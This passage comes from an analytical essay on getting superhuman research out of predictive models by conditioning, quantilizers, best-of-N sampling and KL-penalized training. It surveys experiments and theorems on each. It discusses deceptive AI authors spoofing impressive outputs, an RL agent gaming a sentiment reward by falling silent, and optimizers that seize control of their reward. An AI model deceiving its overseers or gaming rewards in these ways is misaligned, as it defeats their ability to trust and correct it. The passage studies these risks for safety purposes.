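This should work for tasks with answers anyone can check, such as factoring numbers, but it's much harder for safety research. Hubinger and colleagues concede, while discussing machine-checkable proofs, that people know how to formally verify almost none of the outputs they would want from a powerful AI. In their trial with GPT-3.5, a reader grading on confidence and polish would have recorded an improvement when the prompt named a research group, and then moved on to a less probable condition.

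An imperfect measure can also keep rising after real quality has started to fall. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment in which Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton defined a "real" reward and a simpler stand-in that closely agreed with it on a model's ordinary outputs. They trained the model to do well on the stand-in and compared the real reward with how far the model had moved from its starting point. The real reward followed a curve that bends downwards, and users who watched only the stand-in would have no reason to stop at the top of that curve.

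Another problem with the rule is that users find the frontier only by crossing it. To see that quality has stopped rising, they need outputs from at least one condition in which they ask for too much, and they need many such outputs if their grades are noisy. If reading a deceptive AI's text is fatal, as in Lucassen's calculation, users take the risk that the rule is supposed to limit when they make this measurement. A deceptive AI would also want its work to impress, so a sudden jump in quality far down the list might be a worse sign than a plateau.

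Users could instead run the test on solved problems whose answers the model has not seen, find where its scores level off, and go no further down the list when they ask for real research. This assumes that the model's ability levels off at about the same place for both kinds of work, which would need separate evidence. The stopping rule is sound, but following it requires much of the judgement that users hoped to get from the model.

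### Keeping the best of many ordinary outputs

Users can leave the condition ordinary, generate many outputs and keep a good one, instead of describing better work in the condition. The mathematics of this selection is clearer because people have studied it in its own right.

Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed the quantilizer. It starts from a distribution of actions that people trust, such as the actions a human would take, each weighted by how likely the human is to take it. It ranks these actions by some score and picks at random from the top fraction *q*. It imitates the human when *q* is 1, and as *q* approaches 0 it becomes a maximizer, which always takes the highest-scoring action available. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which announced her work, gives the example of a system asked to cure cancer. A maximizer might reduce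 cancer rates by giving people another terminal illness. A quantilizer is less likely to do this because hardly any human would try it.

The safety guarantee takes one line to prove. Write *D*(*a*) for the probability of action *a* in the trusted distribution, *Q*(*a*) for its probability under the quantilizer, and *h*(*a*) for the harm it does, which is never negative. Throwing away everything outside the top fraction *q* and rescaling the rest multiplies the probability of any action by at most 1/*q*. Therefore

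$$\sum_a Q(a)\,h(a) \;\le\; \sum_a \frac{D(a)}{q}\,h(a) \;=\; \frac{1}{q}\,\mathbb{E}_D[h]$$

With *q* at 0.01, expected harm is at most 100 times that of the trusted distribution. If the imitated humans cause a disaster once in a million attempts, the quantilizer causes one at most once in 10,000. If they cause one in every 1,000 attempts, the limit is one in ten, and if they cause one in every 100, the limit is 100%, which guarantees nothing. The quantilizer reaches these limits only if every disastrous action scores in the top 1%. If the score is unrelated to harm, the quantilizer causes disasters as often as the humans do.

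Taking the top 1% means conditioning on the score being in the top 1%. The limit therefore comes from the same calculation as the earlier one about deceptive AIs, with *q* as the probability of the condition under all explanations together.

A common and simpler method is best-of-*N* sampling, in which users draw *N* outputs and keep the one with the highest score. Here, too, no output becomes more than *N* times as probable as before, so best-of-100 has the same worst case as a quantilizer with *q* at 0.01. To compare how far the two methods move from the original distribution, researchers often use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average of the logarithm of the new probability divided by the old one:

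$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, D) = \sum_x \pi(x) \ln\frac{\pi(x)}{D(x)}$$

Its unit is the nat when the logarithm is natural. For a quantilizer every surviving output is 1/*q* times as probable as before, so the divergence is ln(1/*q*), or 4.6 nats at *q* = 0.01. For best-of-*N*, let *u* be an output's rank in the original distribution, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best. The winner's rank has density *N* *u*<sup>*N*−1</sup>, and averaging the logarithm of that density gives

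$$\ln N - \frac{N-1}{N}$$

if there are no ties. For *N* = 100 this is about 3.6 nats. Best-of-100 stays closer to the original because it is less selective: about 37% of the time, none of the hundred samples is in the top 1%.

The table shows how much the selection improves quality if the score measures quality perfectly and quality follows a bell curve. The gains are in standard deviations above the average output.

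| Fraction kept, *q* (or samples, *N*) | Largest possible increase in harm | Average gain, quantilizer | Average gain, best-of-*N* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 (10) | 10 times | 1.75 | 1.54 |
| 0.01 (100) | 100 times | 2.67 | 2.51 |
| 0.001 (1,000) | 1,000 times | 3.37 | 3.24 |
| 0.0001 (10,000) | 10,000 times | 3.96 | 3.85 |

Each further row multiplies the possible harm by ten and adds less quality than the row before. Selection would bring larger gains if a few outputs were worth vastly more than all the others, which may well be true of research. But the proof about harm also applies to benefit, so if an output's value is never negative, selecting the top fraction *q* can raise the average value by at most a factor of 1/*q*.

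### When the guarantee fails

The proof requires that whatever the score leaves out can only make things worse. Carey (2019), in *How useful is quantilization for mitigating specification-gaming?*, drops this requirement. He splits true performance into an explicit score, which is available to the system, and an implicit part, which is not, and assumes that human demonstrations are adequate on average in the implicit part. If there is an upper limit to how good the implicit part of an action can be, a quantilizer has the best guarantee available. If there is no limit in either direction, only plain imitation has any guarantee, because the demonstrations might include enormously harmful and enormously beneficial actions that cancel out on average, and a selection could keep the harmful ones and drop the beneficial ones.

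Carey also tested quantilizers on three altered computer tasks: driving a car out of a valley, making a one-legged robot hop, and playing video pinball. He gave each system a misleading score. The hopping robot, for example, earned points for leaning forward, so an optimizer learned to lean forward and fall over. In all three tasks, the optimizers got high scores by doing the wrong thing, and the quantilizers did better. A quantilizer with *q* at 0.01 also clearly beat plain imitation in the hopping task, but quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two, including pinball, the only task where the theoretical guarantee applied. Carey's abstract therefore overstates the results when it claims that quantilization "outperforms baselines on these tasks".

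Long projects are also a problem because selection compounds with each step. MIRI reports that Taylor found ordinary quantilizers to behave poorly in repeated games. A system that takes the top 1% of actions at each of three successive steps can make a particular sequence a million times as probable as it would be without selection, and research usually takes more than three steps.

### Power and risk together

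Adam Jermyn applied this to predictors in *Quantilizers and Generative Models*. Nobody can write down a trusted distribution of human actions, so the natural way to get one is to train a model on human text and prompt it with a good person describing how they plan to do a task. A single sample from that model is about as capable as a random good person. It is very unlikely to take over the world, but also very unlikely to solve problems in quantum chemistry, because both are improbable in the distribution.

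Taking more samples makes an unlikely output more likely to turn up. In Jermyn's example, the model might first predict a very capable biologist of a kind who probably exists today. With stronger selection, it might predict a more capable biologist than is likely to exist, or the same biologist having the best insight of their life. It might also predict a deceptive AI posing as a biologist. A more capable human author's work can also do more damage, for example if a beneficial technology makes pandemics easier to engineer. Jermyn concluded that a quantilizer is more dangerous than the underlying model to the extent that it is more powerful.

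He also thought it was a poor use of computing power. A hundred samples give less than seven bits of selection, where each bit halves the set of candidates, and a million give about twenty. He suspected that the same computing power would be more useful for training a bigger model.

Taylor had suggested a workaround called targeted impact, in which a quantilizer only needs to have a low impact within a restricted domain, not overall. MIRI describes it as a possible way to get more of the benefits of maximization without proportional downsides. Jermyn could not see where the improvement came from, because the procedure looked identical to ordinary quantilization, and he asked readers to explain it.

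One commenter thought Jermyn's concern was misplaced, because quantilizers are supposed to be safer than agents that optimize freely, not safer than the model they sample from. The commenter expected the purely statistical downside of filtering to be fairly unimportant, and vulnerabilities from an unsafe training distribution to matter much more. Training a second model on the filtered outputs might also avoid the extra computation.

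The inequality largely supports the commenter. The risk of harm is at most the base rate multiplied by 1/*q*. If the base rate is one in a billion, selecting the best of 10,000 outputs carries a risk of at most one in 100,000. If it is one in 50, users cannot safely select even the best of ten, so Jermyn's point still holds unless the base rate is tiny. A predictor's base rate is also hard to know, because the bad outputs may be concentrated among the impressive ones that users seldom see until they start selecting.

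Another commenter said that the guarantee depends on a limit to the hidden harm of each action, and Jermyn doubted that useful limits exist. The proof requires only a limit on the average harm, so a single action may be arbitrarily bad if it is rare enough to keep the average small. But a limit on the average is about as hard to establish in practice, because nobody can estimate an average that depends on catastrophes that have never happened.

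### When an optimizer stays close to an imitator

Sampling takes a lot of compute long before it becomes very selective, a limit that training does not have. Developers can impose a condition by fine-tuning the model with reinforcement learning that rewards some outputs and penalises drift from the original model, measured by KL divergence. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022), by Tomasz Korbak, Ethan Perez and Christopher Buckley, argues that this amounts to Bayesian inference. Results about how well the penalty restrains an optimizer therefore also apply to conditioning.

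Michael Cohen, Yoshua Bengio, Marcus Hutter and Stuart Russell consider a case in which people trust some human not to do certain things. People train a model to imitate that human, then train an optimizer that must stay close to the imitator. The paper's result on whether the optimizer also stays close to the human is discouraging.

An optimizer can have a small divergence from the imitator and still have a large one from the human. Suppose the human never does *X*, but the imitator can't rule this out and gives *X* a probability of one in a million. An optimizer that behaves exactly like the imitator has zero divergence from it, but infinite divergence from the human, because it sometimes does something the human never would. Training the imitator keeps the human's divergence from the imitator small, and the penalty keeps the optimizer's divergence from the imitator small, but neither limits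 the optimizer's divergence from the human.

Their main theorem says how bad this can get. The imitator in the theorem is an ideal Bayesian one that starts from the universal prior, so a hypothesis about the human has a weight of 2<sup>−*L*</sup> if the program that expresses it is *L* bits long. Now suppose that something unprecedented happens, an event *E*. For every hypothesis about the human there is a twin that makes identical predictions until *E* and afterwards predicts that the human will pursue the optimizer's goal almost perfectly. The twin's program is longer by at most

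$$\Delta = K(U) + K(E) + K(v\,\xi) + d$$

bits. *K* stands for the length of the shortest program that computes something, *U* is the goal, *v* is the score that the optimizer aims for, ξ is the imitator's probability for the history so far, and *d* is a small constant. The twin therefore starts with at least 2<sup>−Δ</sup> times the weight of the original hypothesis. No data from before *E* can change that ratio, because until then the two have predicted the same things.

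Once *E* has happened, the imitator gives a weight of roughly 2<sup>−Δ</sup> to the human behaving like a near-perfect optimizer. An actual optimizer can adopt that behaviour by incurring about Δ bits of divergence once, then continue for the rest of its existence with almost no further divergence. If Δ were 30 bits, for example, the weight would be about one in a billion and the total divergence about 21 nats.

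More data about the human helps little. As the data grows, some simple events happen for the first time, so *E* has to be slightly more complicated. But Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event that has not yet happened grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. They compare this to self-driving cars, which keep encountering unprecedented road conditions despite enormous datasets.

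The theorem is alarming only under further assumptions. Near-perfect pursuit of the goal must be bad, for instance because the surest way for a system to get maximum reward is to seize control of whatever issues the reward. The optimizer must also be clever enough to find such a strategy and be allowed a divergence of at least Δ. The ideal imitator is also impossible to build, since it considers every computable hypothesis. The paper calls this the main limitation of its negative results, but argues that the ideal represents extremely careful and open-minded reasoning, so its failure is a reason to worry about systems that come closer to it.

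The experiment used Mixtral-8x7B, a language model that had only been pre-trained. Mixtral wrote both sides of a conversation between a teacher and a student, and then an agent was trained to take over the teacher's lines. A small sentiment classifier scored how positive the student's replies were, and the agent received that score as its reward. The agent's total divergence from Mixtral was limited to either 10 or 20 nats per 256-token episode.

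With an allowance of 20 nats, the agent learned to say nothing. The student then tended to say nothing too, and the classifier gave an empty reply a neutral score of 0.5. The agent used much of its allowance on the first few silences. After that, Mixtral itself assigned a high probability to further silence, so staying quiet used almost none of the allowance. The agent also switched from double to single spacing to fit more empty replies into the episode. With 10 nats, it produced silence less reliably, although it used nearly all its allowance trying. In comparisons of transcripts, GPT-3.5 chose the untrained model's teacher over the 20-nat agent 89% of the time and over the 10-nat agent 85% of the time.

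An allowance of 10 nats corresponds to a probability of about one in 22,000, and the researchers doubt that even that share of real conversations has a teacher who repeatedly answers a student with silence. If they are right, the agent stayed within 10 nats of the imitator but moved further than that from the people the imitator imitates. In longer conversations with the same total allowance, the 10-nat agent gave empty replies about as often as in shorter ones, and the 20-nat agent gave them more often, although the divergence per token was lower. The researchers therefore advise developers to monitor total divergence rather than divergence per token.

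The evidence comes from one model, one task and a handful of training runs, one of which was discarded because the agent had learned too little. The paper also acknowledges that it did not confirm the whole argument. In the theorem, the dangerous behaviour is simple because pursuing a simple goal well takes only a short program, whereas silence is simple whatever the goal. The experiment does support the claim that an optimizer can push an imitator into a simple pattern that the humans it imitates would rarely show, and that this takes little selection.

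This argument requires only that the imitator be uncertain what people would do in an unfamiliar situation, and conditioning on unprecedented work creates such a situation. Unlike the argument about a deceptive AI, it doesn't require a hidden author in the predicted world. Ordinary sampling is still fairly safe, because it produces a one-in-a-billion behaviour about once in a billion tries, and best-of-100 raises that to at most one in ten million. A quantilizer would have to keep only the top one in 485 million outputs to match an allowance of 20 nats. Reinforcement learning can select that strongly without drawing half a billion samples, so users who impose their conditions by training have more reason to worry than users who write prompts.

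Cohen and colleagues propose an imitator that is pessimistic instead of open-minded. It keeps a set of credible hypotheses and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns. If the set contains the true hypothesis, which they can make highly probable, the imitator gives no action a higher probability than the human does. An optimizer that stays close to this imitator must then stay at least as close to the human. When the hypotheses disagree, the probabilities add up to less than 1, and the system stops and asks a person for help with the remaining probability.

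Nobody could run this imitator as defined. According to the paper, a practical approximation needs new ideas and would probably permit "decently-superhuman performance", but not the best that a superhuman system could achieve. The probability that the system asks for help shrinks towards zero over time. But it asks most when its hypotheses disagree, which tends to happen on tasks unlike anything the human has done, and users most want predictions for those tasks.

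## Experiments on conditioning models beyond their data

Nobody can yet test the plan on research that people don't know how to do, but researchers have tested how predictors respond to ambitious conditions in other tasks. Most of the clean experiments use video games and simulated robots, where the condition and the quality of the result are both numbers. A researcher can ask a system for a score of 80, record the score it gets, and count how many games in its training data reached 80.

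### Asking for a score

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Decision Transformer*, trained a network of the kind used in language models on recordings of gameplay. Each step of a recording lists the total reward the player went on to collect, then the state of the game, then the player's action. The network learns to predict the action from what comes before it. At test time, users fill in the total they want. The network predicts what a player who was going to reach that total would do, a program carries out the action and subtracts any reward from the target, and the cycle repeats. The network is conditioned on the target and only predicts actions, without comparing them to see which is best.

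Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022), in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*, wrote down the ideal form of such a policy:

$$\pi(a \mid s, g) = \beta(a \mid s)\,\frac{P(g \mid s, a)}{P(g \mid s)}$$

Here β(*a* | *s*) is how often the players in the data chose action *a* in state *s*, and *g* is the requested total score. This is Bayes' rule again, conditioning on a score instead of a prompt. The policy shifts towards actions that tended to come before that score.

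Conditioning can achieve a lot when the target is uncommon but well within the data. In one of the games Chen and colleagues used, the player must pick up a key in the first room to be rewarded for reaching a door in the third. Random play succeeds 3.1% of the time. A network trained on 1,000 random games and conditioned on success succeeded 71.8% of the time, and one trained on 10,000 random games did so 94.6% of the time. Across nine datasets of simulated robot movement, Decision Transformer averaged 74.7 on a scale where an expert scores 100. A network trained to imitate the same recordings without a target averaged 46.4.

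However, imitating only the best 10% of the recordings, a much cruder method, often worked just as well. Chen and colleagues trained networks this way, and across eight robot datasets the networks averaged 56.7, against 56.1 for Decision Transformer. With plenty of data, the condition seems mostly to pick out good behaviour that the recordings already contain. On Atari video games, where the researchers used far less data, discarding 90% of it hurt performance. In Breakout, the networks trained on the best 10% scored 28.5 and Decision Transformer scored 267.5, on a scale where a professional player scores 100.

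Chen and colleagues varied the target score over a wide range. They reported that requested and achieved scores were highly correlated in every task and matched almost perfectly in the game Pong and for two simulated robots, HalfCheetah and Walker. On some Atari games, such as Seaquest, they requested scores higher than any in the recorded data and concluded that the model is "sometimes capable of extrapolation". But Seaquest was the model's weakest game, with a score of 2.5 on a scale where a professional player gets 100. Exceeding very poor recorded play is only modest extrapolation, because there are many ways to play slightly better.

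### When the system stops responding

Later studies were less encouraging about targets outside the data. Nguyen, Zheng and Grover (2022), in *Reliable Conditioning of Behavioral Cloning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, showed that performance may get significantly worse when users ask for scores higher than those in the data, and attributed this to both the quality of the training data and the design of the networks. They partly addressed the problem by training the policy to stay close to the recorded behaviour when the target is out of range. The policy then handles extreme requests more reliably because it responds to them less. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) calls a target far above the data "an extrapolation request" and notes that the training objective does not constrain how the policy responds to it.

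Yang and Zhang (2026) provide the best recent measurements in *Return-to-Go Is More Than a Number*. They raised the target return in steps of 100 points, from the lowest to the highest return in the benchmark, and ran 30 episodes at each step. They measured fidelity by the root-mean-square gap between the requested and achieved scores. For Decision Transformer, this gap averaged 21.4 on a scale where 100 is expert play. On HalfCheetah, the policy hardly responded to the target. This contradicts the near-perfect match that Chen and colleagues reported, and Yang and Zhang cite two other groups that also found such policies insensitive to their targets.

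Decision Transformer responded weakly to the target return on a HalfCheetah dataset that contains only medium-quality play. It scores 42.6 on this dataset when asked for a high return. If the targets are spread evenly from 0 to 100, a policy that ignored them and always scored 42.6 would have a gap of about 30 between target and score. The measured gap was 29.2. On a second dataset, which mixes medium and expert play, ignoring the target would have produced a gap of about 47, but the measured gap was 19.8. The network apparently learned to use the target where the data covered a range of scores, and otherwise fell back on ordinary imitation.

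Yang and Zhang compared several newer methods as well. The table gives their averages over nine robot datasets.

| Method | Score when asked for a high return | Gap between requested and achieved scores |
|---|---|---|
| Decision Transformer | 76.2 | 21.4 |
| QT | 89.8 | 34.2 |
| QCS | 90.3 | 32.8 |
| Q-Align DT (Yang and Zhang) | 95.2 | 9.0 |

QT and QCS add a critic, a second network that estimates how much reward each action will lead to, and use it to push the policy towards high-value actions. They score higher than Decision Transformer, but they tend to play well even when users ask for mediocre play. This makes them more useful but less faithful to the request, which someone who looked only at the scores would not notice.

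Yang and Zhang's method improves both usefulness and fidelity, so the two don't have to conflict. It also trains a critic, but penalises the policy only when a higher target leads to an action with a lower estimated value, or a lower target to an action with a higher one. But the method depends on a critic that learned from numerical rewards at every step, and nobody has a comparable set of rewards for alignment research. A critic trained on human ratings of research would have the problem described earlier, in which a stand-in for quality keeps rising after the real quality has started to fall.

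The improved method also eventually stops responding to higher targets. Its best score on the medium HalfCheetah data was 65.3. A policy that met every target up to 65.3 and scored 65.3 on all higher ones would have a gap of about 11.8. The measured gap was 12.4, so nearly all of it could come from targets the method couldn't reach. When the researchers trained the critic with targets shifted further upwards, scores generally improved and the gap grew slightly. They kept the shift moderate because large shifts can make training unstable.

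A policy that ignores an excessive request is relatively safe, because it does what the people in its data would usually have done. If a predictor used to produce research behaved this way, users who asked for a breakthrough would receive an ordinary paper. They would waste some effort and might mistake that paper for the best the model could do.

### How rarity limits a request

Brandfonbrener and colleagues proved a limit on how far a policy can fall short of its target. Let α be the probability that a player in the data achieves the requested total, ε the probability that a step has an unexpected outcome, and *H* the number of steps, each of which pays between 0 and 1. With unlimited data and a perfect learner,

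$$\text{requested score} - \text{achieved score} \;\le\; \varepsilon\left(\frac{1}{\alpha} + 2\right)H^2$$

In a ten-step game where one step in 1,000 goes unexpectedly, a model conditioned on a target that one player in ten reaches falls short of it by at most 1.2 points out of 10. If only one player in 100 reaches the target, the limit rises to 10.2 points, which guarantees nothing. The limit describes the worst case, but Brandfonbrener and colleagues found examples that come close to it.

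With unlimited data, and if nothing unexpected ever happens, the limit is zero for any target that the data contain, no matter how rare. A finite number of recordings adds a second error term, which is also proportional to 1/α and shrinks only with the fourth root of the number of recordings. To keep the same guarantee for a target ten times as rare, users would need about 10,000 times as many recordings.

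One example is a fully predictable game in which moderately ambitious requests do harm. The player first chooses between a good route, which pays 1 point for every correct step, and a poor route, which pays half a point. The players in the data step correctly one time in ten on the good route and half the time on the poor one. Earning *k* points takes *k* correct steps on the good route, which has a probability of 0.1<sup>*k*</sup>, and 2*k* correct steps on the poor route, which has a probability of 0.25<sup>*k*</sup>. A player who scored 3 points is therefore about 16 times as likely to have taken the poor route as the good one, and a player who scored 5 is about 98 times as likely.

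Raising the target score makes the policy more likely to take the poor route, until the target exceeds the most that route can score. In a 20-step game, that limit is 10 points, and the chance of a recorded game scoring higher is at most one in ten billion. Every part of the good route appears in the data, but no target is both common enough to learn from and high enough to select that route. A method that works out the value of each step separately would find it easily.

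Brandfonbrener and colleagues tested the same difficulty by having networks steer a point across a plane towards a goal in the middle. The training data were 100 random walks that drifted towards the top right corner. In one version, the point earned a reward inside the goal and lost the same amount in a ring around it. Almost any walk that reached the goal had spent longer in the ring, so few if any walks had a positive total, and the score-conditioned networks never learned to get one. When the researchers instead made the reward rise gradually towards the goal, high totals were common enough for the same methods to do well, though still worse than IQL, a method that estimates the value of individual steps.

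The researchers tried targets of 0.8, 1.0 and 1.2 times the maximum return with the simpler of their two networks, but reported only the best setting for each task. Their results therefore show that rare successes are hard to learn from, but not how performance changed as the target rose past the maximum.

Another test gave a network a target that its data could not support. Some recordings went upwards from the starting area, and others went from the left side to the goal. To reach the goal from the start, a policy had to follow the first kind of recording part of the way and then switch to the second. The simpler network did this almost as well as the best methods, but it failed when the researchers added recordings that went from the start towards the right. They concluded that its earlier success came from doing what was most common in the data, not from the high target. The most common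 path had happened to lead to a place where other recordings went on to the goal. The HalfCheetah results suggest the same fallback.

*Conditional Sequence Modeling for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the theorem to policies that receive two targets, a high reward and a low cost, where the cost counts violations of safety constraints. The result then depends on the share of recordings that meet both targets, which cannot be larger than the share that meets either one. When few recordings are both safe and successful, the policy may depart substantially from the targets and even violate the constraints. Users of a research predictor would also have two targets, because they want a report that is excellent and written by honest people. If a tenth of relevant documents are excellent and half have honest human authors, the share that meets both targets could be anywhere from zero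 to a tenth, and the condition's success depends on that share.

### Luck mistaken for skill

Deceptive AIs don't appear in any of these experiments, but there is another rival explanation for a high score, which is that the player was lucky. Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022), in *You Can't Count on Luck*, built tests around this possibility. The simplest has three actions. One of them always pays 1. Another pays 1 half the time but loses 2.5 on average. If players in the data choose at random, a third of those who received exactly 1 got it by gambling. A policy conditioned on receiving 1 therefore gambles a third of the time, and its average payoff is

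$$\tfrac{2}{3}(1) + \tfrac{1}{3}(-2.5) \approx -0.17$$

Paster and colleagues measured a best average of −0.02 for Decision Transformer on this task, although always choosing the safe action would have earned 1. More data cannot fix this, because the model accurately predicts that a third of the runs that earned 1 came from gambling.

The researchers also used the puzzle game 2048, in which players merge sliding tiles into larger ones, and rewarded making a 128 tile. Decision Transformer succeeded about 57% of the time, and increasing its training data from 5% of the recordings to all five million steps made no difference. CQL, which estimates the value of actions, succeeded 70% of the time. In Connect Four, the researchers used an opponent who blocked the rightmost column 80% of the time. Some of the recorded players put every piece in that column, which is a bad strategy that sometimes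 wins. The paper is inconsistent about how well the score-conditioned policy did. On a scale where a win is 1 and a loss is −1, the policy could average no more than 0.2 according to the text, but the table gives 0.8. Both figures are below the 0.99 that the researchers' own method achieved.

Their method, ESPER, sorts the recordings into groups so that knowing the group gives no information about how the random events turned out. It then labels each recording with its group's average score instead of its own. In the gambling task, lucky and unlucky gamblers would be in the same group and have the same low label. Paster and colleagues proved that an ideal score-conditioned policy can reliably reach a goal only if conditioning on that goal does not change the probabilities of events outside the player's control. With ESPER's labels, the policy succeeded 81% of the time in the game 2048.

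Luck would matter for predicted research too. Suppose users condition on a report that a new training method made a model honest. If such methods work one time in 100 and flawed experiments make useless ones look successful two times in 100, about two thirds of the positive reports are wrong. A faithful prediction would describe the method, the experiment and its positive result, but the method would have only about a one in three chance of working when users tried it themselves. Luck is still a less worrying explanation for such a report than a deceptive AI, which would produce the requested result on purpose rather than by chance.

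Brandfonbrener and colleagues give an example in which a tiny increase in the target reward causes the failure. One action always gives a reward of 0.99. The other gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.01 and otherwise gives nothing. A policy conditioned on a reward of 0.99 always takes the first action. Raising the target to 1 makes it always take the second, because only that action ever gives 1, and its average reward falls from 0.99 to 0.01.

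### Where a higher bar stops helping

Russo (2026), in *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement*, worked out when conditioning of this kind improves performance and when it makes performance worse. His results are theoretical and concern a perfect learner. If the condition is success itself, exact conditioning cannot make performance worse, but the improvement may be very small. For a single choice, the relative improvement is the square of the coefficient of variation of the actions' success rates (their standard deviation divided by their mean).

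Suppose players choose equally often between two actions that succeed 49.5% and 50.5% of the time. The success rates have a mean of 50% and a standard deviation of 0.5 percentage points, so conditioning on success gives a relative improvement of 0.01 squared, or one in 10,000. This raises the success rate from 50% to 50.005%, while always choosing the better action would raise it to 50.5%. Russo considers this a fairly benign way to fail, because users can see that the policy has hardly changed.

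Performance can get worse when users condition on a proxy for success, such as a score above a threshold. According to Russo, the gain from conditioning on the proxy divided by the gain from conditioning on true success is the product of two numbers. The first is the ratio of the two coefficients of variation, which measures how much more sharply the proxy separates the actions. The second is the correlation between the actions' true advantages and their advantages according to the proxy. A demanding threshold can increase the first number while reducing the second or even making it negative.

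Russo illustrates this with 100 slot machines, from which players choose at random. One machine reliably pays around 0.9. The other 99 pay 0.5 on average, but often pay close to 0 or 1. The table shows a simplified version in which those 99 machines all have the same payout distribution, the one in the middle of the range he used.

| Payout required | Chance that the reliable machine meets it | Chance that a volatile machine meets it | Share of choices that go to the reliable machine |
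|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 1.0% |
| Above 0.5 | 100% | 50% | 2.0% |
| Above 0.85 | 80% | 25% | 3.1% |
| Above 0.95 | 25% | 14% | 1.7% |
| Above 0.99 | 1.5% | 6.4% | 0.2% |

As users raise the payout threshold in the condition, they at first choose the reliable machine more often, up to about three times as often as without a condition. The benefit then shrinks, and above a threshold of about 0.97 they would do better with no condition. The most damaging condition, a payout above 0.99, fails because volatile machines are more than four times as likely as the reliable one to produce such payouts. The condition isn't especially improbable, since these payouts occur in about 6% of plays.

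This result is the closest these studies come to a curve of usefulness against plausibility. It supports the earlier point that a condition's overall probability matters less than which explanation makes it likely. Observation conditionals, such as expert praise or a confident abstract, are always proxies for success, and the curve's turning point depends on how often poor research produces the same observations. Russo could calculate that turning point because he had chosen every machine's payouts.

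### Beating the experts by averaging out their errors

A model can sometimes do better than everyone in its training data without being asked for anything unusual. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained a model to continue transcripts of chess games and found that it could sometimes play better than all the players in its training data. They proved that sampling at a low temperature can make this possible and tested the claim experimentally.

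Temperature controls how strongly a model favours its most likely outputs. At temperature *T*, the sampler raises each probability to the power 1/*T* and rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose 40% of players find the best move in some position, and 10% make each of six different mistakes. At a temperature of 1, the model copies this distribution and finds the best move 40% of the time. At 0.5 it finds it 73% of the time, and at 0.25 about 98% of the time. Every player makes frequent mistakes, but they make different ones, so the most likely move is better than the typical player's move.

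This works only if the players make different mistakes. If 45% of them fall into the same trap and 40% find the best move, a model that always picks its most likely move will fall into the trap every time. Low temperature also makes rare insights even rarer. If one player in 10,000 sees a brilliant sacrifice, ordinary sampling will find it about once in 10,000 tries, but a model at low temperature will practically never play it.

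The chess result and the score-conditioned policies therefore exceed their data in different ways. Averaging out errors, as in the chess result, recovers something already scattered across the data, because many people each got most of it right. Extrapolation, as in the score-conditioned policies, requires the model to produce behaviour that nobody in the data showed, guided only by the trend from worse to better. In research, averaging could correct slips in algebra, missing control experiments and careless citations. A report without such errors would be useful, but if a problem needs an idea that hardly any researcher would think of, averaging makes that idea less likely to appear.

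*Adjusting the Output of Decision Transformer with Action Gradient* (2025) distinguishes recombination, which joins parts of known trajectories, from finding a better action than any recorded in the same situation. It describes Decision Transformer as excellent at recombination but shows that it has only a limited ability to find better actions. Brandfonbrener and colleagues had found that Decision Transformer failed completely even at the easier of their recombination tasks, so the evidence on recombination is mixed. Both papers give reason to doubt that a target score alone gets such a model to find better actions than those in its training data.

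The chess model's prompt was an ordinary game, but low-temperature sampling can create an improbable condition as the game continues. If a person finds the best move 40% of the time, the chance of finding it 20 times in a row is about one in 90 million. A model trained only on games between people might infer from its own moves that the player was unusually strong, which would be harmless, but a model trained on the whole internet would have reason to infer that the player was a chess program. Something similar could happen with a long research report that contains no human slips, although the chess study did not test for this.

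### The missing measurement

No published study appears to plot usefulness against plausibility for a language model that has only been pre-trained. The GPT-3.5 trial described earlier measured neither. The game experiments measured both, but a game score is far simpler than a condition in ordinary language, and the networks were trained only on recordings of one task. These experiments can show that a condition may stop working and several ways this can happen, but not how improbable a research report has to be before a large language model starts predicting a different author.

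An experiment would need a series of increasingly improbable conditions, and tasks whose answers researchers can check but the model has not seen. The conditions might range from a student's solution to a prize-winning paper to a textbook from decades in the future. Researchers would need three measurements for each condition.

Experimenters could estimate the probability of the condition by letting the model write many documents freely and counting how many meet it. This is impractical for rare conditions, but they could break those into steps. If a tenth of the generated mathematics papers report a new theorem, and a hundredth of those settle a famous problem, the combined probability is one in 1,000. A thousand or so samples at each step would give a rough estimate, which would include hoaxes as well as genuine papers.

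Usefulness is the share of answers the model gets right, minus the share it gets right under an ordinary condition. The researchers would also need to estimate the model's best possible performance, perhaps by training a copy on solved examples. Otherwise, if usefulness levelled off, they couldn't tell whether the model had reached the limit of its ability or had stopped responding to the condition.

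Fidelity is the hardest of the three to measure. Researchers could have the model continue each document until it names the author, date and source, and record how often these indicate a person, a work of fiction or a machine. These labels would have the same weakness as the author lines in the earlier GPT-3.5 example. A better test would compare the output with real documents that the model has not seen, but no such documents exist for the least probable conditions, which matter most to the plan.

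An artificial collection of documents would avoid this problem because researchers would know each author's type, as Andreas did with his artificial encyclopedia. Suppose they train a small model on a million documents about puzzles with checkable answers. Honest authors write 990,000 of them and solve the puzzle once in 1,000 attempts. Impostors write the other 10,000 and always claim a solution, but every solution contains a subtle error. Of the 10,990 documents that claim a solution, only 990 are honest, so a faithful model conditioned on the claim should produce an honest solution about 9% of the time. If honest authors solved one puzzle in 100, the figure would be about 50%, and if they solved one in ten, about 91%. Lucassen's formula gives the same percentages with a spoofing probability of 1.

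Researchers could train a series of such models to test whether real networks follow that curve, including when the condition is rarer than anything in the data. The result would not show how much probability a large language model assigns to impostors in the real world. But if the small models produced correct solutions much more often than the formula predicts, that would be evidence that networks can learn to give favorable completions to unlikely requests.

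## Ways to ask for more without lowering plausibility as much

Written as odds, Lucassen's formula combines the starting probability of a world without a deceptive AI (*n*), the condition's probability in such a world (*c*) and the spoofing probability (*s*):

$$\text{odds of no deceptive AI} = \frac{n}{1-n} \times \frac{c}{s}$$

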